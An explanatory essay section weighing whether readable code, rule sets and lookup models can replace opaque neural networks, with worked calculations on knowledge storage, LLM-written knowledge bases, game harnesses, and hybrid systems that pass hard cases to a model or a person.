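A different argument starts from how much knowledge neural networks store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies, each with randomly generated facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the facts were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record them. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

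A model with 9 billion parameters, the size of the moderation model described earlier, could therefore hold

9 billion × 2 bits = 18 billion bits = 2.25 gigabytes

A printed page has about 3,000 characters at one byte each, so this is as much data as 750,000 pages. Reading them at two minutes a page would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

The real number of pages would be much higher, because ordinary language is a wasteful way to record facts. The invented birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so each contained about 16 bits of information. The sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996." uses 40 characters, or 320 bits, to record those 16 bits. If all the stored facts were like this one, they would fill about 15 million pages.

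But a model can store 2 bits per parameter under good conditions, and real training data are less favorable. The table shows how the first calculation changes under other assumptions. Its figures follow from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, except for the estimate of 3.6 bits, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites from later work.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Pages for 9 billion parameters |
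|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate from later work | 3.6 | 1,350,000 |
| Model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training | 2 | 750,000 |
| Model sees each fact about 100 times | 1 | 375,000 |
| About 100 times, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | 0.05 | 19,000 |

Even the lowest figure is far more than anyone would read before approving a model, but people can use a database safely without reading all of it. If a chatbot looks up Anya Forger's birthday, it can show the entry it used, and an editor can correct that entry without changing the others. People could also check a random sample, although they would probably miss a single false entry planted among a billion.

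The storage argument also applies only to facts. A model has to store the founding year of an obscure club because it can't work out the year by reasoning. Li argues that skills such as reasoning and following instructions are different, because better training fits them into fewer parameters. On some standard tests, a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023.

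To test this, Li asked models of known size up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. If facts can be compressed as skills can, newer models should score higher than older ones of the same size, with scores rising by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Scores actually rose by 0.13 points a month, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

Li's result slightly strengthens the case for readable systems, because it suggests that a database could replace the bulky part of a language model. The remaining part would have to understand questions, decide what to look up and write the answer. It may be smaller, but the smaller networks that do this today are no easier to read, and the storage argument can't be used to estimate how long an equivalent program would be.

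### Knowledge bases written by language models

Language models can produce the kind of facts that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) built a program that starts from a topic such as Plato. It prompts a language model for related concepts and the relations between them, saves the answers as statements in the logic language Prolog, and repeats the process for every new concept. One statement might be that Plato founded the Academy. The finished expert system runs without the language model, and an expert can correct any line of it.

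They estimate that nearly 30,000 such queries would yield about 750,000 statements for $325. The prices and text lengths they list imply a figure closer to $1,500. Even at that price, each statement would cost about a fifth of a cent, while Cyc's cost nearly $7 each, more than 3,000 times as much. Skalse is therefore right that language models remove most of the labor of writing facts down.

The statements also seem to be mostly true. Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked ten random lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. They found two wrong lines among the 250 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote them and one when GPT-4.1 did. Some lines are hard to get wrong, though, because they only label something as a concept or mark two concepts as related.

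An automatic comparison with Wikidata, a public database, at first confirmed only 36 of 76 statements. Most of the apparent contradictions came from mix-ups over names, such as looking up a 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After correcting these and leaving out statements that Wikidata didn't cover, Garrido-Merchán and Puente counted 60 of the remaining 62 as correct.

These tests measure whether the statements are true, not whether the system can answer questions. The closest thing to a test of use was loading 25 knowledge bases and running one simple query on each, which worked without errors. A system that contains only true statements can still give bad answers because other statements are missing. For example, a standard Prolog program with no line recording that Plato taught Aristotle will answer "false" when asked whether he did. The topics were also the kind that encyclopedias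 cover, whereas Lenat was mainly concerned with knowledge that nobody bothers to write down. The experiment doesn't show whether language models can supply that knowledge in a usable form.

### Predicting the next word by looking it up

Segerie and Gédéon see the central question as whether readable code could ever match systems like GPT-2 or AlphaZero, a neural network for board games. Researchers have partly answered this for GPT-2 by building more transparent models for the task it was trained on, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but no language model wrote these models.

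Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a program that predicts text by looking it up. It takes the text so far, finds the longest ending that also occurs in a large collection of documents, and counts which tokens follow it there:

P(next token) = times the ending occurs with this token after it / times the ending occurs

Suppose the text ends in "international conference on", and the collection contains this phrase 30 times. If "information" follows it 18 times, "learning" 10 times and "machine" twice, the program gives "information" a probability of 60 percent.

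Infini-gram predicted 47 percent of tokens correctly on a varied collection of human-written text, compared with 29 percent for an older method that looks at no more than five tokens. When it found a match of about 16 tokens or more, it was right over 75 percent of the time. It is good at finishing long words and common phrases but poor at recalling facts, such as when it has to predict the first part of a name that answers a question.

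*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) added a search through the text itself. If an article has already mentioned an "international conference on learning", then "learning" becomes a better guess the next time "international conference on" appears. The model, Induction-Gram, also finds passages that are similar but not identical. The table gives the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly in three collections of text. The models in the first three rows divide text into tokens differently from those in the last three, so scores are comparable only within each group.

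| Model | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram, 9 billion tokens to search | 16.7 | 25.5 | 22.7 |
| Induction-Gram, same | 41.8 | 27.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 52.3 |
| Infini-gram, 383 billion tokens to search | 33.5 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Induction-Gram, same | 49.4 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 62.2 | 57.1 | 64.4 |

Induction-Gram trails GPT-2 by 5 to 12 points. The better of the two lookup models trails LLaMA2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023, by 13 to 18 points, and today's largest models are presumably further ahead. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports gains of up to 25 points over other interpretable models but still describes the gap with opaque models as only narrowed.

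The difference in usefulness is probably larger than the difference in these percentages. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of "hippopotamus", and lookup handles those well. Infini-gram does badly on the first word of an answer, which is often the hard part. Next-token accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model can hold a conversation, because a good reply can differ from the one somebody else wrote.

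These models are also not fully transparent. The part of Induction-Gram that judges similarity is a small neural network trained to imitate a large one. Without it, the search through the text finds only exact matches, and accuracy on FineWeb falls from 28.3 to 19.6 percent. Infini-gram has no such network, and a reader can trace every prediction to the documents behind it. But nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to find out what it might predict in the future, just as nobody can take in the collision-avoidance tables as a whole. The earlier weighing rule therefore counts against Infini-gram, because its accuracy gap is large and inspection has only a small chance of finding a fault.

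### Games and repeated workflows

Code has replaced language models much more successfully in tasks with fixed rules. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model's actions to the outside world and returns the results. In a chess competition for language models, 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write programs for 145 text games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku, that check each move and make the model try again if the move is illegal. After about 15 rounds of correction on average, the programs allowed no illegal moves in tests on new games.

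Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that play 16 one-player games entirely on their own. While a program was in development, it scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × r

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. A program that followed the rules but achieved nothing therefore scored 0.5. The search took about 89 rounds per game on average. The table gives the average reward over the 16 games.

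| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Generated program alone | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a generated move checker | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

A fairly weak model wrote programs that played about as well as a much stronger model. The programs' small lead over GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning is not conclusive. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the programs on three, with eight ties, and Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 only five times per game to save money. The programs also had many rounds of practice on each game. But they cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. The rewards don't measure how easy the programs are to understand, so anyone who wants to use them for safety reasons would have to check that separately.

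Lou and colleagues kept the model in two-player games and added only the move checker. They call these games much harder because a player has to reason about the opponent. With the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56 percent of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38 percent.

Many office tasks resemble the one-player games. Suppose a company receives 500 invoices a month in the same electronic format. For each one, an agent finds the order number, compares the amount with the order and approves the payment if they match. After a language model has done this a few times, it could write the steps as a short program, and an accountant could read it to confirm that it never approves more than the order allows. The program couldn't handle an invoice on which the supplier has added, "As agreed with Maria, please hold back half until the repair is finished." Somebody has to understand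 the sentence, find out what Maria agreed to and decide whether it changes the payment.

Agents can also collect such programs as reusable skills. Segerie and Gédéon cite Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and writes a new function whenever it needs an ability. People can read the functions to see what the agent can do. Voyager writes them during play, but Segerie and Gédéon would have people review the whole collection first and delete any skill for fighting humans. This review limits the agent's actions even if nobody understands how it chooses among them.

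### Work that still needs the language model

For less predictable tasks, recent studies keep the language model and improve the code around it, called the harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that looks for patterns in its own failures, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps a change only if tests show it hasn't broken anything else. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried this with three language models on three collections of tasks, including repairs to real software. The success rate on held-back tasks rose in all nine combinations of model and collection. In the best case, the overall rate more than doubled. The harness is readable code, but the language model still makes the decisions.

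*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and makes a similar distinction. Code can hold an agent's plans, records, tools and tests, but according to the survey it does not replace perception, human goals or the model's own reasoning. For instance, an agent might write a test to check that its software runs, but the test can't establish that the software is what the customer wanted.

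Nobody has shown by experiment that readable code must fail at such work. Before testing, Lou and colleagues excluded nine games in which players write freely, so they have no scores for these games. One is Mafia, in which most players try to identify those secretly working against them, and the culprits try to talk their way out of suspicion. A short program could count the votes and make sure everyone gets a turn. But to decide whether "I was only quiet because I was tired" is a lie, it would have to interpret the sentence in light of everything the players have said. The text classifiers described earlier had trouble with irony and quotation even in single comments, so Mafia would probably be much harder for them.

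## Splitting the work: rule sets that pass hard cases to an opaque model

Developers can divide work by case instead of giving code and a language model different parts of the same task. A rule set decides the cases it covers, and an opaque model decides the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares this to a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor diagnoses textbook symptoms and calls in experienced doctors for anything unusual. Wang did not use a language model to write the rules, but rules written by one can be used the same way.

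### How the rules and the opaque model divide the cases

Wang's hybrid has two lists of rules, one positive and one negative. If a case meets any positive rule, the answer is yes. If it meets only negative rules, the answer is no. If it meets no rule, the opaque model decides. Wang defines the hybrid's "transparency" as the share of cases that the rules decide.

Training looks for the rules that minimize

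share of cases misclassified + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency share

The constant θ₁ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of rules, and θ₂ sets how much to give up for having the rules cover a larger share of cases. Suppose a new rule would cover another 5 percent of cases and raise the error by 0.2 percentage points. With θ₁ = 0.001 and θ₂ = 0.1, the penalty for the added error and the longer list is 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. The reward for the added coverage is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is larger, so the method adds the rule. With θ₂ = 0.05, the reward is only 0.0025, so the method leaves the rule out.

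The search starts with the opaque model alone and adds or removes one rule at a time. It needs the opaque model's answers on the training cases but no knowledge of how the model works, so a hospital could put rules in front of a model it had bought.

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) also presents a version that uses a weighted score instead of rules. A score above an upper threshold means yes, a score below a lower one means no, and the opaque model classifies everything in between.

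### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 cases are easy and 3,000 are hard. The rules get 3 percent of the easy cases wrong and would get 25 percent of the hard ones wrong. The opaque model's error rates are 2.5 percent on the easy cases and 15 percent on the hard ones.

| Who decides | Errors on 7,000 easy cases | Errors on 3,000 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model alone | 175 | 450 | 625 |
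| Rules, then opaque model | 210 | 450 | 660 |
| Rules alone | 210 | 750 | 960 |

Using rules for every case adds 335 errors. Passing the hard cases to an opaque model adds 35, and people can still read the logic behind 70 percent of the decisions.

The split can be more accurate than the opaque model alone. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) fitted the rules first, then trained the opaque model with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. This made the opaque model up to 2.27 percentage points more accurate on those cases. If it reduced the error on the hard cases above from 15 to 13 percent, the total would fall to 600.

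### How large a share the rules can take

The table shows the share of cases that rules could decide before accuracy fell noticeably below the opaque model's. Where the table gives a range, the share depended on which opaque model the rules worked with.

| Task | Cases | Share decided by rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 89–91% | Wang |
| Reoffending after prison | 11,645 | 65–82% | Wang |
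| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 61–82% | Wang |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 1,000 | 43% | Wang |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 100,000 | 10–26% | Wang |
| High income (Adult) | 48,842 | about 70% | Ferry and colleagues |
| Employment in Texas | 203,358 | about 70% | Ferry and colleagues |

Wang's hybrids used at most five rules. His figures for the share of cases the rules decided are probably somewhat optimistic, because he reports the largest share he found on the test data. Ferry and colleagues selected their models on separate data before testing them. On the COMPAS reoffending data, they consistently found hybrids more accurate than the opaque model alone. In one hybrid, three rules on age and prior crimes decided 43 percent of cases, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 68.1 percent.

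On other tasks, rules can't take over any share of the cases without lowering accuracy. When Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon and whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped, accuracy fell steadily as rules took over more cases. On the coupon data, the best opaque model was 77.4 percent accurate and the best interpretable one 67.8 percent, so there were few easy cases for the rules to take.

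The loss in accuracy can be large. Wang predicted which medical crowdfunding campaigns would raise less than a tenth of their target. A neural network that used the first week's donations and views was 96 percent accurate. A hybrid whose seven rules decided 82 percent of cases was 77 percent accurate, or 1,900 more errors per 10,000 campaigns. Part of the loss comes from the rules having less information. Wang limited them to what organizers enter at launch so that people could get warnings early.

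The share is also hard to control with Wang's method. When Ferry and colleagues reran it with the same settings, the share varied widely because the search is partly random. Their own method lets the user set a minimum share, such as 70 percent, and then finds the best rule list that meets it on the training data.

### Generated rules with a language model behind them

RuleChef, which has a language model write regular expressions, can pass any message that no pattern matches to a language model. Kovács and colleagues don't report how accurate this combination is, but their results on the 200 banking messages give a range. The rules answered 125 messages and got 3 wrong. The language model got 4 wrong when given all 200. If all 4 were among the 75 messages without a matching rule, the combination would make 7 errors and be 96.5 percent accurate. If none were, it would make 3 errors and be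 98.5 percent accurate. The combination is therefore at most 1.5 points less accurate than the language model alone, although a single message in such a small test is worth half a point.

RuleChef can also learn its rules from the inputs and outputs of a language model already in use. After 50 observed calls it had 40 rules, which replaced 48 percent of the calls and were right 96 percent of the time when they gave an answer. Nobody had to label any messages, but the rules may copy the language model's mistakes.

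CLIPPER's weighted rules would suit Wang and Lin's two thresholds. In the earlier example about incomes, everyone starts at −0.57, and a person who meets the first rule gets 0.47. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the first rule alone would not settle the case, so an opaque model would decide it. Kumar and colleagues built CLIPPER to decide every case itself, so how well such a hybrid would work is unknown.

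### A high share can cover little of the harm

When the transparency share is 70 percent, people may have inspected much less than 70 percent of the risk. In the example above, the opaque model makes 450 of the 660 errors, or 68 percent. If an error on a hard case does five times as much harm as one on an easy case, the opaque model causes 91 percent of the harm. This could easily happen in a hospital, where the patients with unusual symptoms may also be the sickest.

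The earlier rule for weighing errors therefore needs another factor. Let s be the share of a fault's harm that falls on cases the rules decide. The split is better than the opaque model alone if

p × d × s × H > g × N

The split causes 35 extra errors, so g × N is 35. Suppose the fault would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors and a reader of the rules would certainly find it. If 70 percent of the harm falls on easy cases, the split is worthwhile when the probability of the fault is above 5 percent. If 10 percent does, the probability has to be above 35 percent. If 3 percent does, the split isn't worthwhile even if the fault is certain to exist.

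The rules may also explain only one of the two possible answers. One of Wang's hybrids for predicting juvenile delinquency has a single rule, which predicts no delinquency for children who have not answered yes to three questions, such as whether relatives or friends ever attacked them with a weapon. The rule covers 78 percent of the children. Every prediction that a child will offend comes from the opaque model, so the children who most need an explanation can't get one from the rules.

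Wang and Lin trained another hybrid on the same survey, and this one has a positive rule. The rule predicts delinquency if someone has attacked the child with a weapon, someone has threatened the child with one, and the child's friends have deliberately damaged property. A reader can see that two of the three conditions treat violence against the child as a sign of delinquency. A youth worker might well reject the rule for that reason, even if it is accurate.

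### Rules that are wrong about small groups

A rule can be right about most of the cases it covers but wrong about a small group of them. Suppose the 7,000 easy cases include such a group of 100, and the rules are wrong about 60 of those. If the rules make 150 errors on the other 6,900, their overall error rate is still 3 percent. The opaque model might have classified the group correctly, but the rules don't pass these cases to it.

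The training objective can keep such a fault in place. Adding an exception to the rule would send the 100 cases to the opaque model. If that model is wrong about 15 of them, the exception prevents 45 errors and lowers the first term of the objective by 0.0045. But it also lowers the transparency share by 0.01. With θ₂ = 0.1, the lower share raises the objective by only 0.001, so the exception is worth making. With θ₂ = 0.5, it raises the objective by 0.005, and training favors the faulty rule. A developer who pushes for a high share may therefore get it partly by keeping rules that make more errors on small groups.

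Small groups are also unlikely to get their own rules. Wang proves that the best hybrid contains no rule that covers less than a share θ₁ of the training cases, and he set θ₁ between 0.1 and 1 percent. Ferry and colleagues started from rules that covered at least 1 percent of cases and kept the 300 with the widest coverage. These limits help prevent rules that fit chance patterns in the data, but they also exclude a separate rule for a rare disease.

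RuleChef is more cautious about rules with little evidence. When two rules with the same priority disagree, it compares deliberately low estimates of their precision. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a rule that was right in 2 of 2 cases gets an estimate of 34 percent, and one that was right in 95 of 100 gets 89 percent. This protects against rules that have matched too few cases, but not against a well-tested rule that fails for one group.

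A person can catch some of these faults by reading the rules. One of Wang's hybrids predicts heart disease for anyone under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178 beats per minute. A doctor would probably object to this rule, because healthy young people reach that rate when they exercise hard.

### Choosing who decides

Anyone who knows the rules can change a case to get a different answer or to change which model decides it. In Wang's crowdfunding rules, a small change can be enough. One rule predicts failure for a campaign that starts on May 20 for a 40-year-old patient, with a target of 50,000 and a 500-word appeal, because the appeal is shorter than 519 words and the target is at least 44,000. If the organizer adds 19 words, that rule no longer applies and another predicts success. If the patient is 50, adding the same 19 words sends the campaign to the neural network, because the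 rule that predicts success requires a patient under 44.

Padding an appeal does little harm, but a person committing fraud could use the same trick to avoid the stricter of the two, whether that is the rules or the model. People can also probe an opaque model, but they need many attempts to find a threshold that they could read directly in a rule.

One defense is to have both the rules and the opaque model check every case. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design for payments in which rules and a language model each answer "release", "hold" or "block", and the strictest answer wins. The rules check the amount and the recipient. The language model checks the stated purpose, which might say that the boss has approved the payment by phone and nobody should call back. Someone who splits a large payment to stay under the limit still has to get past the language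 model. Like the monitors that override aircraft controllers, the rules guarantee that certain payments never go through, whatever the language model answers.

Handschuh and colleagues cite results from a hackathon project that used this design on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The language model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the code checks alone paid 89. The combined system paid none. An earlier version of it, tested on 600 bad invoices its developers had not seen, paid 29, while the model alone paid 337 and the checks alone paid 174. If the model and the checks had missed invoices independently, about 98 of the 600 would have got through. They mostly missed different invoices, which is why combining them helped so much. Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests.

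The combined system raises more false alarms. It wrongly held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. Each further check adds more false alarms, so five independent checks that each wrongly hold 2 percent of payments would together hold almost 10 percent. Handschuh and colleagues advise against the design where delay is dangerous, as with an emergency call.

The system also has to hold a payment when the language model gives no usable answer. One hackathon system recorded a "yes" whenever it could not reach the model, and another recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". Either mistake would let through payments that the model had not cleared.

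### Passing the hard cases to people

The remaining cases can also go to a person. In another of Handschuh and colleagues' designs, rules for university admission decide the applications they cover. In their example, the rules settle two of three applications, and the third, from a graduate of the University of Bologna, goes to an admissions officer. A language model adds a note with its assessment, but the officer decides. If the model keeps giving the same assessment for the same kind of application, that assessment can become a draft rule for a person to approve.

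In this design, an application goes to the officer whenever the rules can't reach a decision, even if the language model is confident. The developer can therefore make sure certain cases always reach a person, for example by excluding patients with asthma from every rule that sends people home.

Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and no measurements, so it is unclear how well people would decide these cases. In the example with 10,000 cases, reviewers who took ten minutes over each of the 3,000 hard cases would need 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work. The split would make fewer errors than the opaque model alone only if the reviewers were wrong about less than 13.8 percent of the hard cases, since 210 + 0.138 × 3,000 is about 625. Cases that are hard for the rules may also be hard for people, and human judges can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers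 showed.

The language model's note might help the officer, or it might lead the officer to repeat the model's mistakes. An organization could find out by withholding the note in a random half of the cases and comparing the decisions with what happened later. That comparison would also show whether the officers are accurate enough to justify their time.

Ferry and colleagues suggest certifying the rules and having a committee of experts check the opaque model's decisions. A larger transparency share would leave the committee with fewer cases, but the experts would never see the rules' mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of rule-decided cases helps only a little. In the example above, a sample of 200 from the 7,000 easy cases would contain about 3 people from the small group that the rules misjudge, too few to reveal a pattern. If reviewers picked 50 people from that group, they would find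 about 30 errors, but they would first have to suspect that the group was at risk.
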